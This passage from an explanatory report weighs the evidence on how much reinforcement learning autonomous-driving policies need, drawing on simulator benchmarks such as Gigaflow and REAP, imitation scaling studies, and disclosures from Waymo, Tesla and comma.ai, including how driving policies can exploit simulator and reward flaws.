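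This set-up avoids one danger of learned simulators, which is that a crash might not count because the world model fails to draw it. The reward code instead detects a crash when the outlines of two objects overlap. The policy could still respond to misleading images. The first two stages of the world model's training included simulated, generated and real accidents, but the last stage before the team used it for driving did not.

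One published example suggests that the other traffic may not react properly. A vehicle blocks the lane, the baseline policy waits behind it, and another car hits the baseline's car from behind. The RL policy avoids the collision by driving around the obstacle. On a real road, the driver behind would normally stop, so the simulator may be rewarding the RL policy for not waiting.

Xiaomi compared its simulator with real driving by running six versions of its driving policy in both and ranking them by how often they made dangerous lane changes and how often they braked too late. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that the rankings matched. This kind of check can reveal exploitation, but the report does not say that the RL-trained policy was one of the six. This matters because a simulator can rank ordinary versions correctly and still misjudge a policy trained to score well in it.

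### A transfer test in car parks

Parking is slow enough for researchers to test RL policies on a real car. *REAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined soft actor-critic with cloning of a rule-based parking planner rather than human drivers. Whenever the planner could find a path from the car's current position, training could copy the planner's action instead of using RL. The probability of copying fell from 100% to zero over 8,000 training epochs.

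The team trained one version of the policy with each of three kinds of rendering, keeping the simulated vehicle and training method as similar as possible. Each version then tried 20 times to park a real car.

| Rendering | Success in simulation | Success on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 79.5% | 0% |
| Mesh built from scans | 76.0% | 45% |
| Gaussian splatting | 82.5% | 70% |

The three policies scored within seven points of each other in simulation, and the one trained in CARLA scored slightly higher than the one trained on meshes. The CARLA policy still failed completely on the real car, despite the cloning. It was probably unprepared for real camera images, on which its perception of free space and obstacles deteriorated, rather than exploiting the simulator. For the policy trained with Gaussian splatting, Li and colleagues attribute most of the remaining loss in performance to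 errors in the car's control system that the simulator did not reproduce.

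## How much reinforcement learning autonomous driving needs

No company or laboratory has published the experiment that would settle how much RL a driving policy needs. The experiment would have to compare two fleets that differ only in whether their training included RL, over many millions of miles on the same streets. People instead base their arguments on simulator scores, the safety records of whole systems, and theory, and they don't all mean the same thing by "need".

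Some people who say autonomous driving needs reinforcement learning (RL) mean that no policy trained without it could drive safely on its own. Others are asking what share of the training signal should come from reward and what share from human examples. Another question is when to use RL. It can train a policy from scratch, refine one already trained by imitation, or help build a separate program that checks the policy's plans.

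Reinforcement learning's share of training depends heavily on how one counts. Cornelisse and colleagues' spiced self-play used 20 billion simulated steps and 30 minutes of human driving, which is only 18,000 steps. The human data was about a millionth of the training by step count, but adding it cut at-fault collisions in replayed traffic by two thirds.

### The case for learning from reward

The usual case for RL has four premises: behavior cloning does not distinguish bad outcomes from good ones, recordings contain few dangerous situations, a car learns to recover only through closed-loop practice, and simulators are good enough to practise in.

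Plain cloning treats a harmless slip and a fatal one alike if the policy gives them the same probability, but a policy can learn about consequences without RL. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one planner to predict how a rule-based score for safety, legality and progress would rate each path on a fixed list. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the scoring code supplies the answer for every path, including those that end in a crash. The weakness of cloning is therefore a reason to train on consequences, but not a reason to use trial and error in particular. A defender of RL can fairly reply that the score is effectively a reward and that its code can miss a collision just as a reward can, so a team that avoids RL may still train on a faulty score.

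Dangerous situations are scarce in recordings. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 5.6 million miles (9 million km) of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), the Gigaflow paper, cites an average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. At that rate, the whole Waymo collection would contain about 11 crashes.

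Near misses are more common than crashes, and showing them to the network more often helps, but it can't teach a manoeuvre that nobody recorded. A simulator can produce any number of crashes, though only of the kinds that its programmers or its traffic generate. A mattress falling off a lorry, for example, appears only if somebody has modelled it. Simulated driving is also mostly uneventful. Gigaflow's training discarded about 80% of its steps because the chosen action had turned out about as well as expected, and this more than doubled the training speed.

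Imitation learning can also teach a car to recover from mistakes. DAgger does this with an expert's labels, and NVIDIA did it with altered images. Both methods need to be given the right action for an off-course position. In an empty lane, that action is to steer back. But halfway through a left turn, with the oncoming car nearer than it was in the recording, copying the recorded human's path may be wrong. RL can learn without being given the right action, which is probably its most important advantage.

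Whether a simulator is good enough depends on whether the policy exploits its faults. Once comma.ai had restricted what its policies could see, they learned to recover in a simulator with visibly flawed images. For policies that maximise a reward, the best evidence from the road comes from Waymo's fleet, but Waymo does not disclose how much of its training is RL.

### Self-play without human driving

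Gigaflow, built by a team at Apple, is the strongest case for training a driving policy without human examples. Its policy drove 1.6 billion km in simulation, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the team's estimate of under $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000. Up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to lorries, shared each simulated world, and one network with three million parameters controlled all of them. The worlds were based on eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road in total, which the team stretched, sheared and mirrored to make 128 variants.

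The reward has nine terms. Cars gain points for reaching waypoints, moving forward and keeping to their lane. They lose points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line on red, and each moment they spend moving. Many of the weights vary at random from car to car, so some cars drive cautiously while others run red lights, and no car can observe another's weights. The simulator also occasionally blinds up to 5% of cars to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake hard at random moments. A policy that relied on other cars to cooperate would do badly.

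Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the reward minimalistic, but it needed some help from the simulator at red lights. The discount factor γ is 0.999 for each step of 0.3 seconds. If the rest of the drive is worth V points, waiting T seconds costs

$$V\left(1-\gamma^{\,T/0.3}\right)$$

With V = 3, a car loses 0.10 points for a 10-second wait and 0.54 for a 60-second wait. If it loses 0.5 points for crossing on red, it would therefore wait at the short light and run the long one. The team capped red lights in training at ten seconds, and the policy also waited at the much longer lights it occasionally met in benchmarks. In this case a less realistic simulator probably produced a better driver, because with realistic lights the faulty reward would have favored running the long ones.

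The team tested the policy, without further training, in three simulators built by other groups. The table also includes two policies that Sisask and colleagues trained in Tartu while working to reproduce Gigaflow's results, one using a Deep Sets network and the other a Transformer. Higher is better in every row except collisions.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier policy | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
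|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 | 18 | 23 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Waymax, collisions | 0.43% | 4.59% | 4.32% | 2.20% |

The earlier CARLA scores belong to a hand-coded driver with access to privileged simulator information, which the Gigaflow team reran in its own set-up. The earlier Waymax figure comes from an older publication and is for a behaviour-cloned policy. The Gigaflow team fixed Waymax's simulated traffic before its own test, so the comparison may slightly favour Gigaflow. Gigaflow's policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the team judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

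These results are good evidence against one kind of exploitation, in which a policy specialises in the gaps in one rule checker. Such a policy would be unlikely to score well on all three benchmarks, because they score driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as much as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalise it and strongly rewards progress.

The tests are a weaker check on the vehicle physics. Gigaflow's simulator ran alongside each benchmark and apparently turned the policy's commands into movement, so errors in its vehicle model could have gone unnoticed. But the model limits sideways acceleration to about 4 m/s², well within the grip of ordinary tyres on a dry road, which rules out the impossible cornering that appeared in Tartu.

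### Three million kilometres among copies

Gigaflow's best-known result is an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, over three times the distance between police-reported crashes for American drivers. The two figures are hardly comparable. The 3 million km come from a simulation in which 50 copies of the policy drove among each other, all set to prioritize safety. The team had removed the random variation in vehicle dynamics, switched to CARLA's regular traffic lights and made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side. They did, though, count any collision or departure from the road as an incident, which is a stricter standard than a police report. The result shows that the policy is extremely good at avoiding incidents when it drives among copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that all their work took place in simulation, and that claims about the physical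 world will first require methods of transferring the policy.

The Tartu scores are far lower, but they don't refute Gigaflow, because Sisask and colleagues' policies had smaller networks, somewhat different rewards and less training, and had never trained on CARLA's maps. In one Gigaflow test, where several lanes merge into one, cars didn't merge reliably after 10 billion training steps but did after 100 billion. The Transformer had only 18 billion. Lack of training can't explain everything, though, because Deep Sets had about 200 billion steps and drove no better overall. At the least, Gigaflow's method seems sensitive to changes that another team would naturally make.

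*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also found that more training was not enough to make self-play policies drive as well among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model as among other self-play policies. It trained the policies for up to 100 billion steps, once with a simple reward and once with a more elaborate one. The paper considers Gigaflow's randomised reward weights a convincing remedy, because they expose the policy to many styles of driving.

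Other papers have kept the principle but changed the simulator. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave all road users the same dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics, rewards and ways of choosing destinations, and still uses no human demonstrations.

### How much human driving to add

Researchers who favour self-play disagree about whether human data helps a policy or holds it back. *TerraZero* argues that an imitation penalty ties the policy to recorded driving instead of letting it explore other behaviour. Chang and colleagues, however, warn that a policy that only maximises reward may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with people.

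Spiced self-play supports adding at least a little human driving, although the benefit was less clear when the other cars reacted. Even the Gigaflow team suggests combining large-scale self-play with recorded human driving scenarios, perhaps through a mixture of RL and imitation, to make policies more robust and help them transfer to real roads.

Lu and colleagues start from imitation and add reinforcement learning. Their combined method, BC-SAC, did best in the hardest scenes, while MGAIL, an imitation method, failed less often on the full test set. This suggests using recordings to teach ordinary driving and a reward to teach situations that the recordings barely contain, although the simulator is also least reliable in those situations.

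The amount of RL in a policy's training can be a misleading measure of the risk of exploitation. Canevaro and colleagues trained their best policy with RL, but much of that training was effectively imitation, because the reward was for staying close to the recorded human. A policy with such a reward loses points if it leaves the human path to exploit a simulator error, so the source of the training signal is probably a better guide to the risk than the algorithm.

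### Closed-loop training without reward

comma.ai has the most practical evidence that a policy can learn in closed loop without a reward, because Goff and colleagues deployed their simulator-trained policies in a driver-assistance system. A human supervises that system and takes over when it fails. Its success therefore leaves open whether a car with nobody at the wheel could also do without RL.

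Tian and colleagues tried to teach recovery without having the policy drive. They started with about 100,000 recorded scenes, moved the car off its recorded path by up to 20 metres lengthwise and 2 metres sideways, and turned it by up to 20 degrees, while simulated traffic reacted. A program then worked out a good path from the new position, and Gaussian splatting generated the camera images. They trained planners on a mixture of real and simulated scenes.

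Two programs served as teachers. The first looked up a recorded human path that led back towards where the human driver had gone. The second was a rule-based planner that knew the exact position of everything in the scene. The first teacher's benefit levelled off early as the number of simulated scenes grew, and the rule-based planner usually gave better results. This supports the point that recovery needs a good response to the new situation, which is not always a return to the human driver's path.

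On navhard, a difficult version of the NavSim benchmark, simulated scenes with a teacher raised DiffusionDrive's score from 27.5 to 32.6 out of 100. A simpler planner that predicts a single path improved from 24.4 to 30.2. Reactive traffic also helped. The largest planner scored 46.7 with 120,000 scenes of reactive traffic, compared with 45.6 with 141,000 scenes of non-reactive traffic.

The highest score, 48.0, came from a planner that learned to predict the ratings of paths. In simulated scenes it received only the ratings, and adding a teacher's path gave almost the same score, 47.7. Tian and colleagues conclude that "reward is all you need", but the planner still learned from human paths in the real scenes. When they trained it on real scenes alone, removing the human paths lowered its score from 41.9 to 38.8.

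The ratings also came from the formula that the benchmark uses to score planners, so some of the improvement could come from learning that formula's quirks, and the benchmark would not reveal this. Part of navhard also uses Gaussian splatting, so it may share visual flaws with the training scenes, and none of the tests involved a real car.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines self-play with DAgger instead of RL so that camera-based policies can learn from less simulated experience. The policy itself then trains without a reward. But DAgger needs an expert, and if that expert was trained with RL, its labels can pass on any exploits it learned.

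### More recordings

Another possibility is that imitation mainly needs more data and larger networks. Baniodeh and colleagues tested how far this goes with 84 networks of 0.9 to 118 million parameters, which learned to predict the movements of up to eight road users from 447,000 hours of recordings. They fitted the prediction loss L to the amount of computation C with

$$L(C) = a\,C^{\,b} + L_\infty$$

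where b is negative, so the loss falls towards a floor, L∞, as computation grows. By their estimates, a team with ten times as much computation should make its network about 4.3 times as large and use about 2.8 times as many training examples.

They don't know what causes the floor. It may come from too little data, overlapping examples, or the limited description of each scene given to the networks. Some loss would remain in any case, because people in the same situation do different things. A limit on reducing prediction loss is therefore not necessarily a limit on improving safety. A policy that reached the floor would drive much like the trained safety drivers in the recordings and would presumably share their weaknesses.

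The team also adapted the networks to control a car in a simulator, where some of the traffic was replayed and some was controlled by imitation models. Larger training budgets led to fewer failures in these 30-second runs. Failures included collisions and making much more or much less progress than the human driver had. This definition favours imitation, and the published count does not separate collisions from differences in progress.

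Additional data may be fairly cheap to collect. For predicting the car's own movements, ten miles of watching other vehicles were as useful as two to three miles of human driving in the car itself. But all the observations came from Waymo's own cars, so footage from other sources might be less useful. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that scaling up supervised training can improve driving, but they did not compare it with RL and do not claim that data alone is enough.

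### What companies disclose

Waymo uses both methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner loop in which the driving model learns by RL in simulation. In an outer loop, an AI model called the Critic flags poor driving on real trips by Waymo's driverless cars, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), RL also contributes to a separate onboard program that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Neither post discloses the reward, the share of training that uses RL, or how much worse the cars would drive without it.

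The evidence for Tesla is second-hand. Sawyer Merritt's notes on a talk by the company's head of AI list RL among the uses of Tesla's learned simulator, alongside testing and other training, but don't give RL's share. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the British company Wayve trains one network for the entire driving task and uses simulation to improve an emergency subsystem. The article does not discuss whether that involves RL.

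The companies' most public disagreement is over pure end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that such systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. They can learn by imitation, RL or both, so rejecting the design does not determine how much RL to use.

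Waymo also has the strongest road record. Its *From the road* (2026) covers 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars were in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury. A policy trained partly by RL in simulation can therefore be part of a very safe car. But these figures are for the whole system, including lidar, detailed maps and the onboard checks, so they don't measure how much of the safety is due to RL.

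The main evidence for each position comes from different places:

| Position | Evidence from simulators | Evidence from roads |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without human driving | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, three benchmarks | None reported |
| Self-play with a little human driving | Cornelisse and colleagues, replayed and reactive traffic | None reported |
| Imitation combined with RL | Lu and colleagues, log replay | Waymo's fleet, with an undisclosed share of RL |
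| Closed-loop training without reward | Goff and colleagues, lane tests | comma.ai's driver assistance, with a human supervising |
| More recordings | Baniodeh and colleagues, partly replayed traffic | None reported |

### Less RL, better simulators or separate tests

Using less RL limits how far an exploit can move a car's behavior away from human driving, but it doesn't solve the problem. NVIDIA's PilotNet networks exploited a simulator without any reward, and comma.ai's policy trained only on recordings failed most of its lane-centre tests. A team that gives up RL also loses practice in situations where no teacher can demonstrate a good response.

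Developers can fix a simulator's faults once they know about them, and RL can help to find them. Gigaflow's developers trained policies until collisions and departures from the road were extremely rare, and found that programming errors caused many of those that remained. Some cars were counted as leaving the road because of gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide. The developers watched videos of the incidents, fixed the errors and trained again. This works only for errors that reduce the policy's reward, because errors that increase it don't show up as failures.

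Greater realism can also bring out faults in the reward, as it would have at Gigaflow's red lights, so teams have to recheck the reward whenever they improve the simulator.

Testing outside the training simulator can catch faults nobody anticipated, if the test does not share them. Testing in CARLA exposed the detours around Tartu's stop lines because CARLA's rule checker works differently. Waymo argues that without a strong Critic, its driving model risks "grading its own homework". Yet according to Waymo's 2025 post, the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model were wrong about how quickly a cyclist can stop, for example, all three could inherit the mistake. The onboard limits and the data from real trips offer some protection.

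Even a separate test stops being independent if developers keep using it to choose between versions of a policy, as NVIDIA's engineers showed when they repeatedly selected networks by their simulator score. A team therefore needs some tests that it doesn't use for training or selection.

Testing on real roads is the most independent check, but it requires a lot of driving. A car would have to drive about 2.5 million km without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than once per 829,000 km. Strictly speaking, the count starts again with every new version of the policy. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could cover that distance in about a week. A research group with one car could not do so in any reasonable time, so it has more reason to keep RL close to human driving.
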